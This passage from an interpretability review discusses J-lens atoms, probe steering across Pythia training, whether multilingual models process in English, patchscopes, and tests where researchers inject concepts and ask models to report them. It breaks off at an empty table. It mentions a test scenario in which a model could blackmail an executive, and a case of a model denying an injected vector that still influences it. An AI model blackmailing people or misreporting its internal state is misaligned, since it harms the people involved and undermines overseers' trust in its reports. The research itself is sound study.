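The model may still need an early representation of France to name it, even though the ablation had no effect on naming. Nanda expects ablating a J-lens atom to remove only a fraction of the concept. What remains may be enough for naming, or later layers may infer France again from the sentence. The naming task also started at a high success rate, so a moderate loss of information might not have changed the answer. But neither point explains why the model became more likely to say France when it had to avoid the word.

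The early and late *France* atoms are different vectors that share a label, so they can have different uses. An ablation that covers both bands would combine opposite effects in the avoidance task, so the net effect could be close to zero even if both effects were strong.

In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues added the atom for a different capital at the last token of a prompt asking for a country's capital, scaled to the full length of the activation. The model reliably named the new capital only when they did this at layer 28 of 34 or later. But swapping the country atom at the country's own token worked best at layer 20, where the model gave the new country's capital in 73% of pairs. In this model, an atom can therefore influence later computation at depths where adding one at the last token doesn't reliably make the model say its word.

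### Answers that appear before the written reasoning

The same question arises when a model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They checked whether the final answer ranked first in the J-lens readout at any layer and position before the first word of the reasoning.

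The correct answer ranked first early for 92% of questions that required one fact, 43% of those that combined two facts, and 63% of those that required several deductions or changes of state. A plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5% of cases in each group. For puzzles about the order of several objects, the correct answer ranked first early in only 5% of cases, no more often than a wrong one.

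An early answer might influence the reasoning that follows, or the model might work out the answer again from the written steps. The readouts are compatible with both. Zahedi and colleagues note that they can't show that the model uses the early answer, because they made no edits in this experiment. They propose swapping the answer at the question's tokens and checking whether the reasoning changes or only the conclusion does.

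### Directions that become readable before they steer

All of these experiments used fully trained models. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined how readability and causal effects develop during training, using probes instead of a vocabulary-space dictionary. It covered six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Four families of tasks tested a simple contrast between answer formats, resistance to distracting cues, the ability to override a learned preference, and interference from related material.

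For each combination, Xun trained a linear probe to predict the target variable. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the intervention was

h ← h + λŵ

Xun measured how much this changed the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any other token, then compared the result with the effect of random edits of the same length at the same place.

The probes were almost perfect from the first stage onward. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.99 in every model on the development data. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. For the largest model, the corresponding measure rose from 0.52, close to chance, to 0.91 by the end of training.

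Steering along the probe directions usually had no measurable effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. The only clearly positive effect occurred in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. The other four exceptions were negative and occurred within the first 2,000 steps.

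By chance alone, about two of the 48 results would fall outside this range, so five is not an extraordinary number. The early negative effects are more convincing as a group, because all twelve results from the first two stages are negative. Results from the same model at different stages may not be independent, but this pattern would be unlikely if the signs were random. The paper's subtitle describes representations that become readable before they become causal, but most of the directions in these data never became measurably causal.

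The effects were also very small. The largest changed the score gap by 0.016, which alters the odds between the two answers by about 1.6%. For the two largest models, this is below the typical effect of a random edit (0.029 and 0.033). Xun reports that stronger pushes did not help either, but does not give the strengths tested. This makes the pushes hard to compare with the edits in Gemma, some of which were as long as the activation itself.

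Xun proposes that models represent the target variable more strongly as training progresses but rely on it less. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. The steering effect at the end was 0.108% of that size, or about 0.002, which is far below the level of noise. Dividing such a small effect by a growing number gives a shrinking ratio whether or not the model's reliance on the variable changes.

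A probe's direction may also be a poor choice for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the difference between two class averages, Δμ, with the direction that a standard linear classifier uses to tell the classes apart:

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

Σ_W describes how activations vary within each class. The classifier corrects for this variation, which can give it a very different direction from Δμ.

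For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, (s + n, 0.1n), where s is the signal and n is unrelated noise. Subtracting ten times the second coordinate from the first recovers s exactly, so the best probe points along (1, −10). The two classes differ only along (1, 0). If later layers use the first coordinate, steering along the probe's direction is about ten times weaker than steering along the class difference, because a push of length one moves that coordinate by only about 0.1 instead of 1.

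Xun's results are therefore evidence about the probe directions, not about every representation of the target variable. Xun accepts this limit and restricts the claims to adding a fixed direction at one layer. Xun also acknowledges the narrow tasks, the small number of model sizes and training stages, and the reduced sensitivity in larger models. The tests of both preregistered hypotheses, about when steering would begin to work across model sizes and over training, were indeterminate. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, found weaker effects in the same direction, which count as weak evidence under the study's own rules.

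The probes scored almost perfectly at step 1,000, when the models could barely answer the questions. The probes may have detected differences in the wording of the prompts rather than an answer the models had worked out. That would make it less surprising that pushing along the same directions did not improve the answers.

Xun suggests that steering large models may require directions chosen for their causal effects rather than their readability. J-lens atoms meet that condition on average, but the *Spanish* atom shows that meeting it on average doesn't guarantee an effect on every task.

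## English words found in the processing of other languages

A dispute about multilingual models centres on the difference between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. When a model reads French and writes Chinese, vocabulary readouts of its middle layers often show English words. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) documented this with the logit lens in Llama-2, a family of open-weight models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese.

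Each of their translation prompts listed four words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word to translate, such as the French *fleur*. They chose answers that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could follow the probabilities of 花 and *flower* from layer to layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither language had a noticeable probability in the first 40. English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese only in the last ten. A fill-in-the-blank task in Chinese gave the same pattern.

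### Three accounts of the same readout

On the pivot account, the model translates its input into English words, works with those, and translates the result at the end. On the shared-concept account, it works with representations that belong to no language but lie closer to English output directions than to those of other languages. On the idle-readout account, English words can be read from the activation but don't affect the answer.

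An invented example shows why a readout can't separate the first two accounts. Let the first coordinate of an activation stand for the concept of a flower and the second for language, with Chinese positive and English negative. The rows of the unembedding matrix are

u_flower = (0.8, −0.6) and u_花 = (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (10, 0) contains the concept but no language, yet it gives *flower* a score of 8 and 花 a score of 6, which makes the English word about seven times as probable. The activation (8, −6), which contains the English word, also ranks *flower* first. If later layers add 3 to the second coordinate of (10, 0), the scores become 6.2 and 8.4, and the model answers in Chinese without having translated from English.

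Wendler and colleagues favour the shared-concept account. They measured how closely the activations align with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely the rows align with one another. This ratio stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of the activation in the English phase therefore lies in directions that the logit lens doesn't detect, which could hold a concept along with information about the context and the target language. But Wendler and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so their results don't show which part of the activation the model uses.

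### Moving a concept between languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this by copying activations between translation prompts. In one experiment on Llama 2 7B, the source prompt asked for the Italian translation of a German word, and the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning. They copied the activation at the last token from the source prompt to the target prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. If the source word means "book" and the target word means "lemon", the model's answer shows what the copy transferred.

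Copies from layers 0 to 11 changed nothing, and the model answered with the Chinese word for lemon. Copies from layers 12 to about 16 made it answer *limone*, the Italian word for lemon, and copies from later layers made it answer *libro*, the Italian word for book. The output language reached the last token at an earlier layer than the concept did, so a copy could change the language without changing the concept.

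The result is compatible with shared concepts, but also with a separate translation process for each pair of languages. To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept over languages. They took activations at the word to be translated from five prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs, and inserted the average at the French word in the target prompt, from a chosen layer upwards. If each activation is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_i, the average is

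z_C + (z_1 + … + z_5) / 5

Averaging activations across languages leaves the concept part intact if the model represents the concept the same way in each language. If the model instead had a different representation for each language, the average would be a blend that no translation process could use. The average gave the Chinese word for the source concept a higher probability than an activation from a single prompt did. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement. Several other models also showed the improvement from averaging across languages, including Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual.

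The comparison is weakened because Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt containing the correct answer. In a follow-up experiment less exposed to this problem, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept over prompts in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish and had the model define it in French. The definitions were about as similar to reference definitions as those the model gave when asked directly.

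These experiments are strong evidence against separate concept representations for each input language, but they don't exclude the pivot account. If the model turns the German, Dutch and Russian words for book all into the English *book*, the average of those activations still contains *book*, and the model can translate it into Chinese. The experiments also don't show whether the English word read from the activation has any effect, because the copy transferred the whole activation.

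A failed copy would have been harder to interpret. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) explains, for a similar experiment, that success requires both a language-neutral concept and an output language aligned with it. A copy could therefore fail in a model that has the concept but whose output language is not aligned with it.

### Steering with vectors from English sentences

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centred view. They applied the logit lens to four open-weight models while the models generated sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while words such as the French *du* and *le* usually did not. For Mandarin, the share of generated words whose English equivalent appeared in the readouts ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B to 71% in Gemma-2-27B. Whether a model works through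 English may therefore depend on the kind of word and on the model.

Schut and colleagues then intervened with steering vectors for 72 target words. For each word, they made a topic vector in each language by taking the difference between the activations for sentences about the word and for contrasting sentences. They added a topic vector and a vector for the desired output language, and counted a trial as a success if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They reason that vectors from all languages should work about equally well in a universal concept space, so the models must select these words in English.

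That inference assumes that sentences in each language give equally accurate estimates of the concept. The models saw far more English in training, so their activations for English sentences may be less noisy. Suppose every vector is the same concept direction plus unrelated noise. In English the noise is half as long as the concept part, and in Dutch it is the same length. When both vectors are scaled to the same total length, the English one moves the activation about 26% further along the concept direction, even though that direction is not specific to either language.

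The steering result excludes fully separate processing in the input language, because an English vector should then have little effect on a Dutch sentence. It fits both the pivot account and a shared concept that lies close to English. Another experiment by Schut and colleagues fits the shared-concept account well. They blended the activations for "the capital of Canada" in two languages, and accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages. This is expected if each activation is the sum of the fact and its language, because any blend then preserves the fact. However, the models tended to answer the blends in English, which Schut and colleagues take as further evidence of an English-centred space.

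### Changing a Chinese answer with English atoms

A J-lens swap tests the English word directions themselves, unlike the steering vectors, which came from whole activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and the middle-layer readouts showed the English words *big* and *bigger* alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the *big* and *bigger* atoms for *long* and *longer*, the answer changed to 长 ("long"). The word *Chinese* also appeared in the readouts. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately represents the language it should answer in.

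The simplest form of the idle-readout account predicts no change from the swap, so the change counts against it on this prompt. On other tasks a readable word can be idle, as the *Spanish* atom was when the model continued a Spanish passage. But this result is weaker evidence than the *spider* swap, because *long* and 长 are translations of each other. Their atoms probably overlap, so the edit may have raised the score of 长 directly. Comparing the edit with a direct swap of 大 for 长 at different depths, as in the two-step questions, would test this.

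Even without this overlap, the swap would not show that the model represents the antonym in English. The label on a J-lens atom reflects an average effect over the texts used to compute the lens. Suppose the model has a language-neutral direction for bigness, and a small push along it raises the score of *big* by 1 in English text and the score of 大 by 1 in Chinese text. If 90% of the lens's texts are English and 1% are Chinese, the average effects are 0.9 on *big* and 0.01 on 大. These averages are also the inner products of the direction with the two atoms, so the lens will show *big* whenever the direction is active, even in a Chinese prompt, and an edit along the *big* atom will change the neutral concept. A lens computed from mostly Chinese text would show 大 instead, even though the model is the same.

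In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses on English and on Chinese text for Ministral-3-8B, an open-weight model, and applied both to the same activations. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt, whereas lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts. He and colleagues conclude that the language of the tokens in a readout does not establish the language of the computation.

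They also looked for what the conflicting readouts have in common. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, so that each row becomes a sum of a few features that related words can share. Any lens score then splits into contributions from these features. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the same feature contributed most to the top token of both the English and the German lens for 81% of prompts. For the English and Chinese lenses on Ministral, the figure reached 78%. The two lenses often give different words for what looks like the same content, as the shared-concept account predicts. However, the features describe output directions, and the comparison did not test whether the model uses that content.

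The choice of texts can't explain the original Llama-2 result, because the logit lens isn't fitted to any texts. The English words must score higher there because of where the activations and the rows of the unembedding matrix lie. The invented flower example shows that this can also happen without an English word in the activation.

### Tests that disagree

Other ways of identifying a language from the same activations find much less English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with a method that does not use the vocabulary. For each layer, the method models the activations from each language as a cluster and calculates which cluster a new activation most probably belongs to. The logit lens assigned substantially more probability to English than the clusters did, especially between 50% and 75% of the models'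 depth. The tuned lens also favoured the languages of the task.

All three methods can bias the results. Clusters can reflect a language's script or tokenization, and the tuned lens's training pulls its readouts towards the output language, which is why Wendler and colleagues rejected it. Bayazit and colleagues also found that English competed less with the target language in Aya-23 and Apertus, which are more multilingual than Llama-2. The effect therefore depends partly on both the model and the method.

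*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) goes further and describes models as "locally monolingual", meaning they process a question in the language of the prompt. GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. This is weak evidence about internal processing, because translation can lose information, and a model that converts everything into shared concepts would also do worse on a question that had lost information.

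The most direct recent intervention is by Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They looked for sentences that Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, translates well in one direction and badly in the other. They copied the last token's activation from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the last token's activation from a successful translation of a different sentence.

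When the successful run was a translation into English, copying at layer 16 made the model switch to English. The control worked just as well, so the copy had transferred an English signal but nothing specific to the sentence. Adding one fixed vector, the difference between the average successful and failing activations, had the same effect. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On a four-option reading-comprehension test, copying from the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question left it near chance. The choice of a specific non-English language took effect only at about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of stages in two other models.

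This partly conflicts with the earlier patching result, where Italian reached the last token before the concept did. The two studies used different models, and one used single words while the other used sentences, so neither order is likely to hold in general. The main result for the dispute about English is that an activation can push a model towards English without yet containing an English word. A pivot would also need English content. From layer 17 the activation contains both content and the English signal, but a shared concept combined with a default output language would produce the same pattern.

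Qian and Scherrer also found that readable information about language does not always have a causal effect. Adding a single vector reproduced the effect of the English signal, but no set of sparse-autoencoder features did. Such features clearly distinguished closely related target languages, yet editing the last token did not change which of those languages the model wrote.

These experiments don't distinguish the pivot from the shared concept, because an English word and its concept usually predict the same answer. Ambiguous English words could provide a test. French and Chinese each have different words for the season (*printemps* in French) and the metal coil (*ressort*), but English uses *spring* for both. If only the English word passed through the middle layers, a model translating from French to Chinese should sometimes confuse the two meanings. If it doesn't, a researcher could exchange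 the activations at the two French words, layer by layer. If this changed the translation from the Chinese word for the season to the word for the coil, at layers where the lens outputs *spring* for both, it would show that the model uses a distinction missing from the English word.

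## Asking the model to read its own activations

A vocabulary readout describes an activation in single tokens and skips the model's remaining layers. Alternatively, we can copy the activation into a prompt that asks for a description of it and let the model write the answer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general method.

### Copying an activation into another prompt

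A patchscope works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and record the activation at one layer and position, for example layer 6 at the last token.
2. Write a target prompt that invites a description. One version lists a few names, each followed by a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run the model on the target prompt up to a chosen layer and replace the activation at "x" with the recorded one.
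4. Run the remaining layers and let the model continue the text.

The two layers can differ. So can the two models, usually with a trained map that converts one model's activations into the other's.

In Vicuna 13B, an open-weight model with 40 layers, the description of Diana changed with depth. Activations from the first two layers produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom, which fits the last token, "Wales". Layers 4 and 5 produced descriptions of royal titles, and layer 6 produced one of Diana, with her dates. The title alone might have been enough to produce Diana's description, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a similar trend across 400 people, places and other entities, with descriptions becoming more like those in Wikipedia over roughly the first five layers.

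The Vicuna result is relevant to why J-lens readouts are empty in early layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts become coherent only at about 38% of the model's depth, whereas layer 6 of Vicuna is at 15%. The models differ, but the result shows that an early layer can contain a recognizable concept in a form that vocabulary readouts miss.

The logit lens is a patchscope that inserts the activation at the last layer, so no further computation follows. Inserting it earlier lets the model's own nonlinear layers decode it, but those layers can also add information. In one experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied the activation for a company's name into a prompt about its chief executive. GPT-J, another open model, gave the right name 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a trained probe. The activation may have contained only the company's identity, with later layers looking up the executive.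 The comparison also favoured the patchscope because it counted as correct if any target layer produced the name within 20 tokens, while the probe made only one prediction.

A correct description shows that the activation contains enough information for the model to produce that description in the target prompt. It doesn't show that the original computation used this information, because the edit changes only the run on the target prompt. A wrong description doesn't prove that the activation lacks the information, either. The Wikipedia scores declined slowly after the fifth layer, possibly because the placeholder's own activations remained in the layers below the insertion and later tokens could still attend to them.

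### An intermediate that arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions where this gap between decoding and use affects the answer. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. They looked for Lennon at the last token of "Imagine", where the first step ends, and for Ono at the last token of the prompt.

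They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance if it still said Yoko Ono when the prompt omitted either the song or the word "performer". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions where it knew each fact separately but failed to combine them.

| Model | Intermediate decoded, right answers | Intermediate decoded, wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired, patching the end of the first step | Wrong answers repaired, patching the last token |
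|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 63% | 62% |

In several models, the patchscope decoded the intermediate answer almost as often when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. Decoding *John Lennon* is therefore little help in predicting whether the model will answer *Yoko Ono*.

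Biran and colleagues propose that the second step sometimes starts too late. Each layer can retrieve only the facts encoded in its own weights. If the layers that encode Lennon's marriage run before his identity reaches the last token, the model can no longer look up his wife. They note that models generally identified the intermediate at higher layers in the cases they got wrong. This evidence is thin, because the pattern holds for only four of the six models, and the average delay in those four ranged from 0.2 to 3 layers.

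Back-patching is a more direct test. The researchers record an activation at a late layer, run the same prompt again, and insert it at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the model process Lennon's identity with layers that had already run before it first identified him. If those layers contain the missing fact, the model can complete the second step.

Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position (last two columns of the table). When it worked at the last token, the activation was usually moved from a high layer to a low one, as the explanation predicts.

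These rates measure how often back-patching can repair an answer, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right one. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. If *Yoko Ono* was already the second most likely answer, one of these many disturbances might have moved it into first place without any new lookup. Back-patching activations from unrelated prompts would show how often this happens. The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pythia 6.9B has fewer layers than LLaMA 2 13B and about twice the success rate at the end of the first step. Under the same scoring, all the questions that the models had answered correctly stayed correct, but this was almost guaranteed because a copy between neighbouring layers changes very little.

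Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier moved an intermediate result to a different position. Vicuna failed most questions of the form "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", even when it knew both facts. They processed the description of the company separately and inserted the activation from its last token at the end of "The current CEO of". Accuracy on 46 questions rose from 20% to 50%, again counting a question as correct if any pair of layers produced the right answer.

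Both experiments show that a model can fail to use an intermediate that its activations contain, and that moving the activation can sometimes fix this. They also suggest why swapping J-lens atoms might fail on a two-step question. The atom may represent the concept well but become active only after the layers that could have used it.

### Models trained to describe activations

More recent methods train a model to write the description. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about an activation. In a natural-language autoencoder, which Anthropic applied to several Claude models, one part turns an activation into text and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that text.

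Training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately, so the text must carry information about it. But the two parts learn together, so they could come to use phrases that help the second part rebuild the activation even though their ordinary meaning is false. Gurnee and colleagues designed their oracle lens to reduce this risk. They trained a reconstructor to turn phrases into directions, froze it, and then trained another model to propose phrases whose directions, summed with non-negative weights, approximate the activation. In Haiku 4.5, these sums explained 31% of the variance in the activations, which were rescaled to even out their natural variation.

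The oracle lens can give phrases where the J-lens gives fragments. In a test scenario where a model could blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed *black*, while the oracle lens produced phrases about exposing his affair. At many other positions, its phrases looked like predictions of the upcoming text.

None of this shows that the model uses the information being read out. In one conversation that Gurnee and colleagues examined, an English-speaking user described drinking vodka late at night, and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The natural-language autoencoder indicated that the model already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed no specifically Russian words at that point. Either the atoms missed the concept or the autoencoder's description was wrong. Only an edit to the activations could show whether an early representation of the user as Russian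 led to the Russian reply.

### Naming a concept that researchers inject

In a patchscope, the model describes an activation from another run. In the injected-concept test, researchers insert a concept into the model's activations and ask the model about them in the same conversation, so they know the right answer. Gurnee and colleagues adapted the test from earlier work by Jack Lindsey, a member of their team.

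They told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what, if anything, it detected. When they began its reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was *elephant*, even though they had injected nothing. *Elephant* was also a top J-lens readout at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. They suspected that the model was partly using the atoms active in the user's message to choose its answer.

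To test this, they added a single atom at every token of the user's message and repeated the experiment for 100 concepts at a range of strengths. The model named the injected concept in most trials and, as in the *lightning* example, only at the point in the reply where the name belonged.

The researchers measured the result at the opening quotation mark before the concept's name. By then the reply already includes the claim that there is a thought to report, so the measurement shows whether the model can name the concept, not whether it noticed the injection. Part of the success follows from the definition of an atom, so the timing of the reports is better evidence than how many there were.

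Gurnee and colleagues then injected the two parts of each concept vector separately, using the same 16-atom split as in the naming task. They tried several strengths and compared each part at its most effective strength. The word part produced reports nearly as often as the raw atoms did. The remainder produced few reports, even at strengths several times larger, and almost none when the researchers clamped the relevant word coordinates.

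The earlier swaps compared the parts at a single common length, so the remainder could have failed because the injection was too small. Testing a range of strengths rules this out. The objection about orthogonality still applies, so the remainder's poor result is probably partly built in.

### Removing the heads that relay atoms

The injection is in the user's message and the report is in the reply, so the transformer's attention heads must carry the information from one to the other. Each layer has many heads. A head's matrix W_OV determines what it writes at one position when it reads a given vector at an earlier position.

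Gurnee and colleagues ranked the heads in the middle layers on two measures. One was gain, the average length of W_OV v over the atoms v, relative to random directions. The other was whether the head preserves labels, meaning that its output for the *lightning* atom, for example, is closer to that atom than to other atoms. They scored each head by the worse of its two ranks and selected the best 1%.

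Setting the output of these heads to zero reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers raised the rate slightly. The model's ordinary predictions changed much less. On general text, its most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens readout stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% for the random heads.

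The drop in reports is strong evidence that the injected atom reaches the answer through these heads, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers chose the heads for their ability to copy atoms, so removing them blocks the path an injected atom would most likely take. The model might also need these heads to retrieve any word from the user's message. A useful control would be to write "lightning" in the message instead of injecting it, and ask the model to repeat the word with the heads removed. Another would be to remove heads chosen for relaying other kinds of directions. Gurnee and colleagues identified such heads but describe no test of removing them.

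### Attempts to reproduce the reports

Lindsey's original test had stricter criteria for success. The model had to say that it noticed an injection, name the concept, do both before it could have inferred the concept from its own text, and remain coherent. Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

An independent researcher repeated this on Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open-weight model than most used in such experiments, and found no success in 400 trials, which covered only two concepts (love and capital letters) at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt. The model also made no false claims in 80 trials without an injection. Weak injections left the text coherent but didn't lead the model to name the concept, while strong ones made it name the concept in text that had broken down into repetition. Trying other layers and intermediate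 strengths did not help.

The researcher tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's training of its largest models, but lists several ways the result could be wrong. For example, the model ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have disturbed its activations.

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) is evidence against that conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from the same family, named the injected concept 20% of the time under Anthropic's original procedure. But performance collapsed when the model had to pick the concept from several options, or when the question about whether a concept had been injected was worded differently.

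The collapse on multiple-choice questions suggests that the injection may produce the successful reports by directly raising the score of the concept's word. An injection that makes the model more likely to say "ocean" can produce a correct report without the model examining its state. If the answer is a letter attached to one of the options, raising the score of *ocean* is not enough, because the model has to use the concept to select the letter. Testing J-lens atoms with multiple-choice questions would separate their built-in effect on a word from their use in answering the question. Number atoms might pass, because in the line-width experiment they controlled the first letter of a number that the model never wrote.

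These replications do not directly contradict Gurnee and colleagues' result, because they used concept vectors made from whole activations instead of atoms, and in the 405B model the criterion included noticing the injection. The difference between vectors and atoms might explain why that model broke down. In Sonnet 4.5, only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance lies in its word part. If Llama's vectors are similar and reports depend mainly on the word part, making that part strong enough requires injecting a lot of other material with it. Injecting atoms alone into the 405B model would test this.

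### A vector the model denies but responds to

Viswanath (2026), in *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, describes a case in which a model seems unable to report something that affects it. He injected parts of concept vectors into Llama 3.3 70B. The model named the concept 80% of the time when he injected one part, but never when he injected the other, and it often denied that any thought had been injected in the second case. Yet this second part strongly raised the probability of the concept's word on neutral text, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) named the concept from either part.

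Viswanath interprets the denied part as lying outside the J-space, but he splits the vector differently from Gurnee and colleagues, who search for a few atoms that approximate it. He ranks the input directions b_i of the average Jacobian by their strengths σ_i and projects the vector onto the top r of them. The projection is the reportable part, and the remainder is the denied part. He then rescales both parts to the length of the original vector.

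At r = 200, the top part held 6.1% of the variance of his concept vectors. The 6% to 7% in Claude measures something different, because it comes from 16 chosen atoms rather than a fixed set of 200 directions, but he takes the match as a sign of a faithful replication. At r = 2,000, the value behind the main result, the top part held about 30%. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so even a random vector would have about 24% of its variance there. The split at this rank is closer to dividing the whole space by causal strength than to separating words from everything else.

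Viswanath also chose the rank after seeing the results. In a first test at r = 200 with six concepts, the top part did better, measured by the probability that the model would say yes when asked about an injection. With 16 concepts the result reversed, and the model named the concept from the leftover part about half the time and never from the top part. Viswanath also found that random directions made the model more likely to say yes than real concepts did, so he switched to counting correct names. He then tried a range of ranks and chose 2,000 because it gave the cleanest separation. The 80% and 0% figures therefore need confirmation on new concepts with the rank fixed in advance.

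A second experiment weakly supports his reading. Viswanath joined the top part of one concept to the leftover part of another, such as justice and loneliness. The model named a concept in three of 12 trials, each time the one from the top part. If both concepts were equally likely, all three would come from the top part by chance one time in eight.

In 32 trials on neutral text, the leftover part raised the log-probability of the concept's word by averages of 13.7 to 21.1 nats. An increase of 21.1 nats multiplies a probability by about 1.5 billion, which is possible only if the word started below one in a billion, because a probability can't exceed 1. A word that started at one in a trillion would still have a probability of only 0.15% afterward. The leftover part clearly affects the model, but we can't tell from these increases whether it changes what the model writes.

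It also raises doubts about whether this part lies outside the J-space. A vector that raises the score of *elephants* so much may well contain some of the *elephants* atom. Viswanath's split allows this. If x is the concept vector, the leftover part's inner product with the atom of word w is

Σ_{i>r} σ_i ⟨a_i, u_w⟩ ⟨b_i, x⟩

where a_i is the response to b_i in the final vector and u_w is the word's readout vector. This sum is zero only by coincidence. By Viswanath's own account, the strengths σ_i decline gradually over thousands of directions, so a good deal of an atom can lie beyond rank 2,000. With the sparse split, the inner product is zero whenever the concept's atom is among those chosen and the weights are fully optimized. The large effect could also come from pushes too strong for a first-order argument, and measuring the inner product would help to tell these explanations apart.

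In a comment addressed to the J-lens researchers, Viswanath asks whether they drew the boundary of the word part by reportability, causality or something else. The claim that the word part is privileged depends on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues claim that, in the injected-concept test, the word part makes a concept available for report. A vector that influences the model while the model denies it is consistent with that claim. It would count against a broader claim that only the word part influences behaviour, but their line-width experiment already rules that claim out, because the model broke lines correctly without any number in the readout.

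A vector that affects the model's output even though the model denies noticing it could still be a problem for their further claim that the remainder's effects on reports and two-step answers pass through the atoms. Viswanath's experiment doesn't test this claim, because he didn't clamp any coordinates and he measured influence by the score of the concept's own word. A stronger challenge would start from the sparse split and test whether the remainder for *spider* changes the answer to a question about legs while the *spider* coordinates stay clamped. If it did, the model would be using the concept without its atoms, whether or not it reported an injected thought.

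Viswanath's result at r = 200 may be more informative than the one he emphasizes. The model never named a concept from the top 200 directions, even after rescaling, though these should have been the easiest to report if a large average effect on the output were sufficient. This result comes from 16 concepts at a single layer, but it suggests that a reportable vector needs the right content as well as a strong effect. If so, the word part's success in Claude can't be explained only by atoms consisting mostly of directions with a large average effect.

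The model's denial is also hard to interpret. Macar and colleagues, whose method Viswanath used to make his vectors, found some features that carry evidence of an injection and others that control whether the model reports it. Suppressing the controlling features made models detect injections more often. Llama might therefore deny a thought that it could name if forced to. Starting its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would bypass the denial and show how highly the concept's word ranks where the reply should name the thought.

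## Ablating the strongest atoms and atoms chosen by label

The swaps and injections described so far each edit one or two concepts, so they don't show how much a model relies on its atoms overall. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed the strongest atoms throughout the text, whatever their labels, and measured what Sonnet 4.5 could still do. In other experiments, they removed only atoms with particular labels, such as *fake* and *fictional*, which allows a more specific prediction about what should change.

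### Removing the ten strongest atoms at every position

The researchers projected out the ten most active atoms at each token position in every layer of a chosen band, then let the model continue. They spared the atoms of the ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, to target words that were active in the model but that it was not about to output. The light, medium and heavy versions cover different ranges of layers.

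On the 50 two-step questions used for the swaps, Sonnet 4.5 normally answers almost everything correctly. Heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. The researchers then ran a set of fourteen tasks, which included the two-step questions:

| Tasks | Result of the ablation |
|---|---|
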